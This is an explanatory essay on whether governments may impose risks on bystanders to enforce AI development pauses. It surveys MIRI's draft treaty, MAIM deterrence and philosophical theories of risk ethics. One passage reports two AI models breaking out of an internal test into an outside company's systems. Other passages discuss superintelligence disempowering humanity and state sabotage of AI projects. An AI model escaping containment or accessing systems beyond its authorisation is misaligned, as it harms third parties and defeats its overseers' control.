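# The ethics of imposing catastrophic risks on non-consenting people to prevent other risks: the case of enforced AI pauses

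## What would an enforced AI pause involve, and whom would it put at risk?

An enforced AI pause is a halt or cap on the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that governments enforce with penalties, sanctions, sabotage or military force. Its supporters want no one to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks) until researchers know how to do so safely. No government has imposed such a pause, but detailed plans exist, and some would allow a state to bomb data centres in another country. Most of the people whom such measures would endanger have no part in AI development and never agreed to the risk. This raises the ethical question of whether governments may impose that risk on them anyway to protect everyone from a greater one.

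A fire engine hurrying to a burning house illustrates the basic terms of that field. When the driver runs a red light, he raises the chance that a pedestrian at the crossing will be hurt. Raising another person's chance of being harmed is called risk imposition. The danger to the pedestrian, considered apart from whether any harm follows, is a pure risk. It is also a countervailing risk, which is a new risk created by a measure against another one. The pedestrian is a third party because she neither started the fire nor is fighting it. Most people accept speeding fire engines, partly because the danger is small and partly because they may need one themselves some day. An enforced AI pause has the same structure, but the disaster it is meant to prevent might kill everyone or might never happen, and enforcing the pause might start a war.

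The fear of superintelligence begins with how developers make AI systems. An automated training process adjusts a model's billions of numerical weights until its outputs score well, and nobody can reliably read the result or set a chosen goal in it by hand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that this method is prone to produce systems whose goals conflict with human interests. A system far more capable than people might disempower them to keep them from making a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else, and humanity could not recover and try again. AI that carries out AI research would leave less time to notice the problem. Dario Amodei,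 head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this kind of research was starting to happen across the industry. Experts disagree about the odds of catastrophe, though many put the chance of extinction at around one in ten.

If the fear is well founded, AI developers already impose a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a small example of this, in which two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worries that a more capable group of AI agents that behaved no better could do catastrophic damage.

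Those who stop AI developers by force would endanger third parties too. In a 2023 article for *TIME* magazine, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that if development continued, everyone would die, including "children who did not choose this and did not do anything wrong". He called for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs. He wrote that states should be ready to destroy a data centre that broke the ban by airstrike, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent such runs. Children caught in a nuclear exchange would not have chosen that risk either. The article was the first prominent statement that a pause might warrant airstrikes and some nuclear danger, and it came up at a White House press briefing. One reader who replied to it on the Effective Altruism Forum saw it as a reason to take seriously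 warnings against "naive utilitarianism", which means adopting extreme measures because a rough calculation of consequences favours them.

### The means of enforcement

Domestic law is the mildest way to enforce a pause. A government can forbid AI training above a certain scale or require a licence for it, and fine or imprison those who disobey. The burden falls first on developers and then on their customers.

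On 12 June 2026, the United States used export-control powers to compel one of its own companies to restrict access to its AI models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic concluded that it had to disable both models for everyone. Officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that blocked users from Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow, that other companies' public models had similar weaknesses, and that this was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

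The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the likely basis as a 2018 statute that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. Officials had often used that power over chip sales to China, but never so broadly. The department ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026), after Anthropic had added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*). The case shows that a government can take a leading model away from its users within hours and without public explanation. It is a weaker precedent for a pause, because the order, as Anthropic described it, restricted access to two finished models and did not limit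 training.

General licensing has no firm basis in American law. A June 2026 executive order provides for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing models and, as Just Security points out, creates no mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only. Nolan reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials assessed the model.

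Chip controls reach beyond a government's own territory. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised processors, and few companies can make them. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposal notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them on machines from a single supplier, ASML. A coalition that controlled those companies could decide which countries receive new chips. Chips already delivered are harder to control, because inspectors have to find them.

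Sanctions can target a whole economy, or particular people through asset freezes and visa bans, while sabotage and armed attacks target the AI project itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how these methods escalate. Spies first gather information on a rival project. Insiders or hackers then secretly corrupt its training data or weights so that the finished model performs badly. If that fails, the attacker can openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on nearby power plants, and then use missiles. No current defence protects an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and building underground takes three to five times as long. The danger to bystanders rises sharply if the target is a power plant, because it may also supply homes and hospitals.

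### The draft treaty and its Article XII

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. The treaty published with the book, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, combines all of these means. Its drafters say they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and that their numbers are best guesses.

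Under Article IV, states would cap the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training, meaning the arithmetic steps a computer performs while adjusting a model's weights. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance notice to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which could refuse them. Smaller runs would face no oversight. These caps are low compared with the training of existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the general cap, and MIRI counts about thirty models that had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

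Article V would give states 120 days to move every "covered chip cluster" into facilities that they declare to the agency and open to its inspectors. A cluster is covered if it has more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia processor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory owns roughly that many. Running at their full rated speed, they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations and about ten weeks to perform 10²³. The limit therefore exempts home computers but covers many machines that have nothing to do with superintelligence.

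Caps on computing alone would not limit AI capabilities for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third of its previous level each year, so a fixed cap would permit ever more capable models. The draft therefore also bans some AI research. It lets the agency's director-general change the thresholds immediately for thirty days when delay would be dangerous, so a training run that was lawful one month could be a violation the next.

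Article XII provides for "Protective Actions" against states or groups that break the limits. These are cyber operations to sabotage AI development, seizure of chips, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. The drafters claim that the right of self-defence under the United Nations Charter provides a basis for these actions.

A state may act on "credible evidence" that someone is conducting, or imminently intends to conduct, activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of the treaty. The draft does not define "credible evidence". Article II also makes the condition easier to meet than it sounds, because it counts any unauthorised development beyond the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A country that trained a medical model at twice the cap without permission would be presumed to be attempting this, whatever its intentions.

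Force is supposed to be a last resort, after trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But states can skip these steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The justification given for pre-emptive action is the speed of the threat, so a state planning an attack could claim this exception in almost any case.

Protective Actions must also be "necessary and proportionate", and states must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The necessity requirement rules out bombing where sabotage would be enough. The proportionality requirement limits states less, because if the harm to be prevented is the death of everyone, almost any number of civilian casualties is small by comparison, and the draft sets no upper limit.

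The article applies to non-parties as well as parties, so the treaty purports to authorize force against people whose governments never accepted it. A state may leave the treaty on twelve months' notice, but under Article XV it must first give up or disable its chip clusters, and it can still face Protective Actions afterwards. Parties promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action or treat it as a provocation, but non-parties, the most likely targets, have made no such promise.

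A state does not need permission before it acts, but it must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, at the start or as soon as security allows. It must stop when the agency certifies that the activity has ended, when the target's chips are verifiably surrendered or destroyed, or when it judges that the threat has passed. An Executive Council then reviews the action. If the council finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can demand extra monitoring, require the attacker to hand over AI hardware or call for sanctions. The article does not provide for compensating people injured by mistake.

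MIRI's fuller report of November 2025 keeps the training caps, the chip limit and almost all of the wording of Article XII, but changes who is in charge.

| | Treaty published with the book | MIRI report, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China at first, with room for others |
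| Council decisions | Mostly by majority, one vote each | By consensus |
| Verification | A new international agency | A technical body, with separate American and Chinese verification efforts |
| Review of Protective Actions | By the council, which reports to a conference of all parties | By the council |
| Amendments | Need the acceptance of every party | Need consensus within the council |

Scher and colleagues defend the change because it reflects where power over AI lies, but it weakens the review for third parties. A council of two that decides by consensus cannot condemn a strike by the United States or China without the attacker's agreement. Under the book's version, a majority of fifteen members could condemn a strike by either country, and states with no AI industry would at least receive the findings.

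The report acknowledges that its proposed agreement would forgo beneficial AI, burden industry and financial markets, and create tools that an authoritarian government could misuse, and that it might have to last for decades. Most arms agreements leave military action unstated, but the report includes it in the text because a clear threat deters better and written rules can restrain abuse. Both reasons have force, but the restraint depends on terms such as "credible" and "proportionate", which the state about to attack would be the first to interpret.

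### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten sabotage of rival AI projects even without a treaty. They coined the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) for a standoff in which these threats deter states from seeking AI dominance, much as nuclear deterrence keeps each side from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. They argue that a state building a superintelligence would endanger its rivals if it lost control of the system and could dominate them if it kept control, so rivals have a motive to disable the project either way. They consider the threat credible because data centres are easy to spy on and hard to protect, and they expect states that recognise this to hold back. In their view, great powers are already in this standoff.

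Under the MIRI plans, states would agree on a numerical limit, open their facilities to inspectors and accept at least some review of the use of force. Under MAIM, a project becomes a target as soon as any rival considers it an unacceptable risk. That rival doesn't have to publish evidence, try sanctions first or answer to a council, and people who live beside a data centre cannot know what would make it a target. MIRI wants a halt that lasts until the technical problem is solved, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want a temporary standoff that pushes states towards mutual inspection.

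They reject a voluntary moratorium, arguing that militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and that states will break treaties not backed by a threat of force. MIRI's drafters would answer that their treaty includes both inspection and force. The plans are similar in that both rely on a believable threat to destroy computing facilities in other countries.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to limit the damage. They recommend that states make their escalation steps known in advance, so that a rival does not mistake sabotage for the start of a war, and build new data centres far from cities. They think missiles are probably unnecessary, but recommend that states develop better cyberweapons to avoid needing them. Governments have no shared obligation to follow this advice, and the stability of the arrangement depends on each side interpreting the other's actions correctly.

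### The 2026 proposals to slow development

Most of the 2026 calls from within the AI industry are far milder. In July about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

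Amodei went further in September with an essay that sets out three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He specified that pacing does not mean halting training. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that the heads of other large AI companies joined the call within days. At the end of the month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

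By November, Amodei was calling for legislation with mandatory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are great and he thinks developers can build it safely. None of these proposals involves sabotage or military force, and only Amodei's legislation would compel anyone. The ethical problem of endangering bystanders to stop AI therefore arises mainly from MIRI's drafts, Yudkowsky's article and MAIM.

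### Who would be exposed

People near a target face the most direct danger. They include technicians and guards at a data centre, residents of the surrounding area and everyone who depends on the same power plant. Building new data centres in remote places would protect many of these people, but it would do little for those near existing ones. An undeclared cluster just above the 16-chip limit could be in a university department in the middle of a city.

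Escalation could endanger people who live far from any data centre. A government whose facilities are under attack may strike back, or may mistake a limited raid for the start of a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues put "broader hostilities", including threats against targets unrelated to AI, at the top of their escalation ladder. Escalation between nuclear powers would put hundreds of millions of people at risk, many in countries that took no side in the dispute.

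Sanctions cause shortages, lost work and higher prices, and they can hurt people who have no connection with AI. MIRI's drafters treat sanctions as a gentler step before force, and they set no explicit limit on how much sanctions may harm civilians. Scher and colleagues would also allow sanctions to press reluctant states to join, so a country with no AI project could face them. The book's treaty also restricts the sale of advanced chips to non-parties, even chips not meant for AI, such as the processors in ordinary phones and laptops.

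A pause would affect people who would have benefited from more capable AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of an illness for which a cure arrived a few years later. He runs a company that profits from continued development, and his forecast is more optimistic than most. But even if AI led to cures much more slowly, people would die during a pause lasting decades who would otherwise have lived. The MIRI plans reduce this harm by keeping existing models in use and exempting safe applications such as medical technology. The patients who still died waiting for a cure would be harder to identify than people living near a bombed data centre, and no one could say afterwards which of them faster development would have saved.

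## Is exposing someone to a risk wrong even if no harm follows?

A state might bomb a foreign data centre without starting a war, and a company might build a dangerous AI system that never does any damage. In either case, the people endangered would usually have no claim under negligence law, which requires proof of actual harm even if the risk was foreseeable and unreasonable. Adar and Perry (2022) describe and challenge this rule in *Negligence Without Harm*.

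The moral complaint looks stronger. In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe describes Beth, who drives home drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. She wrongs him on several plausible views. Smith gives a starker case in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*. Someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man, the chamber is empty, and the man never finds out. No amount of amusement could justify this, a passer-by may use force to stop it, and the state may punish it. Smith takes these facts as evidence that the player infringed one of the man's rights. Other philosophers explain the wrong differently.

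### Risk as a harm

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that a person who is put in danger has already been harmed. She calls this a "risk-harm", distinct from the "outcome-harm" that may follow. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, adapts one of her examples, in which an airline lets a full plane take off with technical defects that could make an engine fail. Every passenger is now more likely to die, and on Finkelstein's view the airline has harmed them all even if they land safely. Endangering people would then be wrong for the same reason as injuring them.

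The legal philosopher Stephen Perry objected that talk of risk mostly reflects ignorance. Suppose a toxin in a factory makes a quarter of the exposed workers ill, but affects only those with a certain bodily trait. A worker without the trait was never going to fall ill, so the 25 per cent figure describes only the group. Perry later accepted that this is too simple for some cases. A toxin can leave a lasting change that makes a later illness easier to trigger, and then the danger is a fact about the worker's body. But Russian roulette played on a sleeping person leaves no such change if the gun does not fire, and a narrowly avoided nuclear war would leave none in most of the people it would have harmed.

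Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes two versions of the harm view. The first holds that being at risk itself makes a person's life worse, because it frustrates their preferences or sets back their interest in autonomy. Maheshwari argues that neither explanation works. The second holds that risk harms people through its effects, such as distress. She accepts this version but thinks it applies only in a narrow range of cases. It would cover people who live in fear of an airstrike or of superintelligence, but not Adam or the sleeper. If distress were the only objection to imposing a risk, keeping the risk secret would also be a defence, because people cannot dread a danger they have never heard of.

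### Risk as a loss of safe options

John Oberdiek agrees that risk is not a harm but thinks it reduces autonomy. He compares risks to hidden traps. If someone has set traps around you, you have fewer safe places to walk, whether or not you know about the traps. In another example, every red car of a certain model explodes when driven, while the blue ones are safe. Buyers have lost the option of safely driving a red one, even if they all choose blue.

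Steigleder replies that the toxin takes no option from workers who lack the vulnerable trait, since they can breathe the air safely. Oberdiek could answer that they don't know this and must treat the air as unsafe. But then their complaint is about possible illness, and so rests on the ordinary interest in not being harmed. Steigleder adds that taking away people's options often doesn't wrong them. Workmen who dig up a pavement force pedestrians to cross the road, but the pedestrians have no serious complaint if the holes are visible and fenced off.

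The account also fits worldwide dangers badly. If an AI system is going to kill everyone, its developer has closed off every safe option, but that is an odd description of what is wrong with killing everyone. If the system turns out to be harmless, the developer has closed off no safe options, even if the decision to build it was reckless. Others look for the wrong in the relationship between the parties. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022), for example, uses the idea of domination.

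### A right against risk

Steigleder thinks the right not to be harmed already includes some protection against danger. If others have a duty not to kill you, they cannot be free to risk your life whenever they like. He imagines two people who find a pistol on a table and do not know whether it is loaded. One aims it at the other and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty, so nobody could have been shot, but the shooter still acted wrongly because a reasonable person would have had to assume that it might be loaded.

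This reasoning also answers Perry's objection. An employer who does not know which workers are vulnerable has to treat all of them as endangered. Similarly, AI developers who could not tell beforehand whether a system was safe cannot defend their decision by showing later that it was. Nor can a state justify a reckless strike on the grounds that the other side did not retaliate.

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends the "Risk Thesis", the claim that we have a broader right that others not impose any risk of harm on us. His main argument is that this right explains much else, including why a scientist needs a volunteer's consent before giving them a dangerous dose of radiation and why the state may punish people for endangering others. McCarthy borrows much of his theory from Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued that a large enough good can make it permissible to infringe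 a right. But Thomson rejected the Risk Thesis, partly because it implies that imposing even trivial risks infringes rights.

Her objection is hard to dismiss, because almost everything people do endangers someone. A man who makes toast creates a chance, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills his neighbour. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and people who heat their homes with coal endanger those who breathe the smoke. An absolute right against risk would forbid all these activities. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Nor would such a right help settle the dispute over AI, since it would prohibit both building advanced systems and using force against the builders.

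Steigleder therefore holds that people have a right not to be exposed to relevant risks without sufficient reasons, but also a limited right to do things that endanger others. He argues that people must be free to impose some risks, because a general ban would restrict their freedom too much, while other risks need special justification, because general permission would do too much damage to other people's well-being. Training a system that might kill everyone and bombing a building beside a town both seem to need special justification, but it is difficult to say what would count as a sufficient reason.

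### Why a probability threshold fails

One solution is to give people a right only against high risks. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* contrasts driving with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, which is plainly unacceptable, with driving with a 1 in a billion chance. A threshold between the two would permit making toast and driving carefully but forbid ordinary Russian roulette.

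It is hard to justify any particular threshold below which a risk of death is too small to be of concern. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, reports that the most common proposals are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, but stresses that people accept these levels and may not be right to. Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that traditional theories of rights set no minimum for harms that are certain. Stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, which makes it hard to explain why imposing a small chance of death would not violate a person's rights.

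A threshold also gives the wrong answer when one act endangers many people. McCarthy imagines a man who wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical cheaply. He can dump it in a pond, which gives one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, or pour it into a river, which gives each of a million people a 1 in a million chance. The table uses a hypothetical threshold under which a 1 in 100,000 risk infringes a right and a 1 in a million risk does not. The last row extends the example to about eight billion people.

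| Act | Risk of death for each person | People exposed | Expected deaths | Does it infringe a right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumping in the pond | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| Pouring into the river | 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 | No |
| An act that endangers everyone | 1 in a million | 8 billion | 8,000 | No |

If the risks in the river case are independent, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one person dies. A death is very unlikely in the pond case, yet under this threshold the man infringes a right only if he chooses the pond. In the last case, independent risks would almost certainly kill thousands. If a single disaster would cause all the deaths, most likely nobody dies, but there is a 1 in a million chance that everyone does. The threshold permits both versions because it applies to each person's risk separately.

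Small risks from many acts can add up too. Suppose that 100,000 decisions to fund, train and release AI systems each add an independent 1 in a million chance of human extinction. Each decision is below the threshold, but together they create a chance of about 9.5 per cent. Splitting an enforcement campaign into many small cyberattacks would hide the danger of war in the same way.

Smith tries to defend the threshold by measuring risk differently. A player who picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, has just a 1 in 600,000 chance of killing the sleeper, but Smith thinks this is still morally very different from making toast. He argues that the sleeper's death would be a normal outcome of the game, since the bullet had to be somewhere, while a death caused by making toast would need a special explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. He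 proposes that people have a right not to be exposed to dangers whose harm would be normal in this sense, however improbable it is.

This test separates the roulette case from the toast case, but it is harder to apply to AI. People who share MIRI's fear of superintelligence would call a catastrophe the normal result of building it, whereas a developer who trusts its safeguards would say that several of them would have to fail first. The test is easier to apply to airstrikes, because retaliation by a bombed country would need no special explanation.

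### Why a duty to compensate is not enough

McCarthy keeps the right against all risks but makes it easier to override. If you urgently need a drug to save your life, you may take some from a neighbour who is away and has plenty, but you infringe her property right and owe her compensation. McCarthy treats risks the same way. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 1 in 10 chance of a 10-unit harm is as bad as a 1 in 100 chance of a 100-unit harm. The greater the burden, the more good an act must do to be permissible. A pleasant drive is enough to justify a tiny risk, but in normal circumstances no benefit would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

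On this view, pouring the chemical into the river infringes a million rights and is worse than using the pond. Smith objects that McCarthy gives rights too little weight, because a neighbour's right means little if a wish for toast can justify infringing it.

The duty to compensate raises another problem. Someone who exposes you to a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100 could pay you $10 immediately, or promise to pay $100 if the loss occurs. Immediate payment brings the paralysis problem back, because drivers would have to find and pay everyone they passed. This is partly why McCarthy prefers the promise. With risks of 1 in 10,000, immediate payments would be due 10,000 times as often as payments for actual losses.

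But a promise to compensate victims is only as good as the promiser's ability to pay. Most drivers could not pay for all the damage they might cause, so letting only people who could guarantee full payment take risks would again bring ordinary life to a stop. Nobody can compensate a victim who has died, and after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid. McCarthy's scale also lets benefits to one person justify endangering another.

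### Hansson's fair-system condition

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which other considerations can override. He calls the problem of determining when they override it the exemption problem, and approaches it by correcting one rule after another.

Risk analysts usually permit a risk if its total benefits outweigh it. This would let a factory endanger its neighbours as long as the rest of the country gained enough, even if the neighbours gained little. Requiring each risk to benefit everyone exposed to it would be too strict, because a pedestrian who gains nothing from a particular stranger's car journey could veto it. But she does benefit from a general practice that allows her to drive as well. People also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone may live near a factory whose products she never buys and use goods from another factory that endangers people elsewhere.

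Hansson therefore allows a risk if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that benefits the exposed person. The system must give everyone exposed a fair share of its advantages, because otherwise a society could give its dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Whoever imposes a risk must justify exposing each particular person, and large total benefits aren't enough.

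Hansson presents the rule as preliminary, and it leaves open how to measure a fair share. It suits traffic and factories better than catastrophes, because drivers and people who live near factories usually survive to benefit from the system. Hansson notes that a nuclear war is too large for good results elsewhere to even out.

### Applying the condition to AI developers

A frontier AI developer has only a weak claim to be part of a system in which people accept risks from each other. Hardly anyone outside a few companies can train a leading model, so most people cannot expose the developer to a similar risk in return. The developer could reply that everyone already benefits from a society that lets inventors take chances. That is a reasonable defence of risks that society can absorb, but not of a risk that could permanently end this exchange of risks and benefits.

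Whether development benefits the exposed person depends partly on how long she would otherwise live. Suppose it carries a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone soon. A healthy woman who expects to live another 60 years would lose six years on average, so to compensate, AI would have to add almost seven years to her life if the catastrophe didn't happen. A patient with one year left would lose about five weeks on average and might gain decades from a cure. The developer could thus meet the condition for the patient but not for the woman. Its case is weaker still if slower development would bring the same cures more safely, because then only the benefit of having them sooner counts.

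Developers currently fail the equity condition. Extinction would kill a farmer who has never used AI as surely as a shareholder, but the shareholder receives far more of the profits. Sharing the gains widely would help correct this, though it would not reduce the risk.

### Applying the condition to an enforced pause

A pause enforced by domestic licences and fines can meet Hansson's conditions fairly easily, because the same law protects everyone and puts few people in physical danger. Patients who would have benefited from faster progress lose more than others. They may have a claim to extra help, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes a version of Hansson's condition in which a fair system may have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease.

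MIRI's draft treaty is plausibly a reciprocal system among the states that join, because they accept the same limits and expose themselves to the same enforcement. States that never joined have made no such exchange. MAIM is less reciprocal, since the residents near a target get no agreed protection in return.

A strike could still benefit the people it endangers. Suppose destroying a data centre would cut the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 5 per cent but give a nearby resident a 1 per cent chance of dying in the attack. Her overall chance of death would fall by about four percentage points. If the original chance of extinction were only 0.1 per cent, the same strike would raise her risk by almost one percentage point. The attacking state therefore needs good evidence about the danger from AI before it can claim to be acting for her benefit.

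Even with that evidence, the strike under Article XII as MIRI has written it would fail the equity condition. The resident would face the bombs with no promise of compensation, while people on other continents would get the same protection from superintelligence at much less risk. A state could come closer to meeting the condition by choosing sabotage over bombing, warning residents where possible and compensating the injured, but it could not give a fair share of the benefits to someone it had killed.

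## When do benefits to many justify a risk to some?

A strike on a data centre could leave the people living beside it worse off and still save far more lives than it took. The simplest way to decide whether saving those lives would justify the strike is to add up expected harms. A government weights each possible harm by its probability, as McCarthy does, and picks the option with the lowest total for everyone affected.

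Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one with the greatest expected total of well-being, apply this method to harms of every size. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) gives an example in which doctors can either cure Ann of a fatal illness or spare some other people a mild headache. If enough people would be spared, their total relief outweighs Ann's life and a utilitarian has to let her die. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon made the same point with the case of Jones, a technician who is receiving agonising electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room. Nobody can free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Most people think the station should interrupt it, however many millions are watching.

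Critics say that adding up harms ignores the separateness of persons, the fact that each person has only her own life to live. C. S. Lewis observed that if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody in the room feels twice the pain. Similarly, no viewer loses more than fifteen minutes of football, whereas Jones suffers all the shocks himself. The objection applies to AI because many benefits of faster development, such as time saved at work, are small for each user. If the critics are right, a developer cannot justify somebody's death by adding up a billion small conveniences.

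### Contractualism

Scanlon's alternative is contractualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. I cannot reasonably reject a principle that burdens me if every alternative would burden somebody else more. People may object only on their own behalf, so the viewers cannot pool their complaints. The station must interrupt the match because Jones has a stronger complaint than any one viewer.

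Like Hansson's fair-system condition, contractualism requires that a risk be justified to each person exposed to it, but it does not require that each of them benefit. One of them may have to accept a loss if every other policy would give somebody else a stronger complaint.

Barbara Fried has pointed out that hardly any act is certain to harm anyone, since even a gun held to someone's head may misfire. Contractualists therefore have to decide whether a person put at risk can complain about the full harm or only about the chance of it.

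The ex ante view judges a risky policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying has a complaint one-thousandth as strong as someone who is certain to die. The ex post view judges the policy by the full harm that somebody will foreseeably suffer, whoever it turns out to be. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting work by Johann Frick.

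### Mass Vaccination

The two views differ sharply in Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill one million children unless the authorities give them all the same vaccine. The table lists three possible vaccines and how each view ranks them.

| Vaccine | What it does | Expected deaths | Ex ante ranking | Ex post ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling | Saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs | 0 | Second | First |
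| Risky | Gives each child an independent 0.1 per cent chance of dying and otherwise a full recovery | 1,000 | First | Joint last |
| Selective | Fails in 1,000 identified children with a known genetic trait, who all die, and fully protects the other 999,000 | 1,000 | Last | Joint last |

One can defend the risky vaccine by considering what is best for each child. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to a child, life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The disabling vaccine gives her 8 for certain, while the risky one gives her an expected 9.99. A guardian who cared only about her would choose the risky vaccine, and the same is true for each of the other 999,999 children. If a child then died, the authorities could truthfully tell her parents that they had done what was best for her, which they could not tell the parents of the 1,000 children whom the selective vaccine was never going to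 help.

Ex post contractualists reply that the risky vaccine is practically certain to kill some child. That child's complaint would be about death, while the strongest complaint against the disabling vaccine is about a paralysed leg. Ex post contractualists therefore have to prefer the disabling vaccine, even though it paralyses a leg in each of a million children. Frick also objects that they treat the risky and selective vaccines alike. About 1,000 children die either way, but under the selective vaccine the authorities know beforehand which ones. Philosophers call people who can be picked out beforehand "identified victims", and people whose deaths are predictable but who can't be picked out "statistical victims".

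### Why the ex post view may forbid air travel

The preference for the disabling vaccine is one example of a wider difficulty. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) reports that several critics argue the ex post view would forbid useful activities such as aviation and bridge building. Air travel is practically certain to kill somebody eventually. A passenger who had to take a train instead would lose much less than a life, and on this view the passengers cannot add their losses together.

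Scanlon answered that people may carry on such activities if they take reasonable precautions. Suikkanen mentions another reply, that aviation also saves lives, so a ban would leave some people with complaints about death too. This may justify aviation as a whole, but it does not justify its luxuries. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, estimates that pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems might kill between 100 and 330 people a year. The figure is rough, but at least one death a year is very likely. A strict ex post view would then seem to require airlines to do without the screens.

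Under the ex post view, whether a policy is permissible can also depend, oddly, on the size of the population. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, imagines polluted groundwater that will cause each of California's 40 million residents to lose a little finger. A chemical would prevent this, but it would give each resident an independent 1 in 40 million chance of dying. If the state government releases it, there is about a 63 per cent chance that somebody dies. If Santa Barbara County releases it for its own 450,000 residents, the chance is only about 1 per cent. The ex post view could therefore forbid the state to use the chemical but permit every county to do so, even though each resident would face the same risk. Like a probability threshold, it would let anyone make a dangerous policy permissible by splitting it into small parts.

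### The Glass Box objection to the ex ante view

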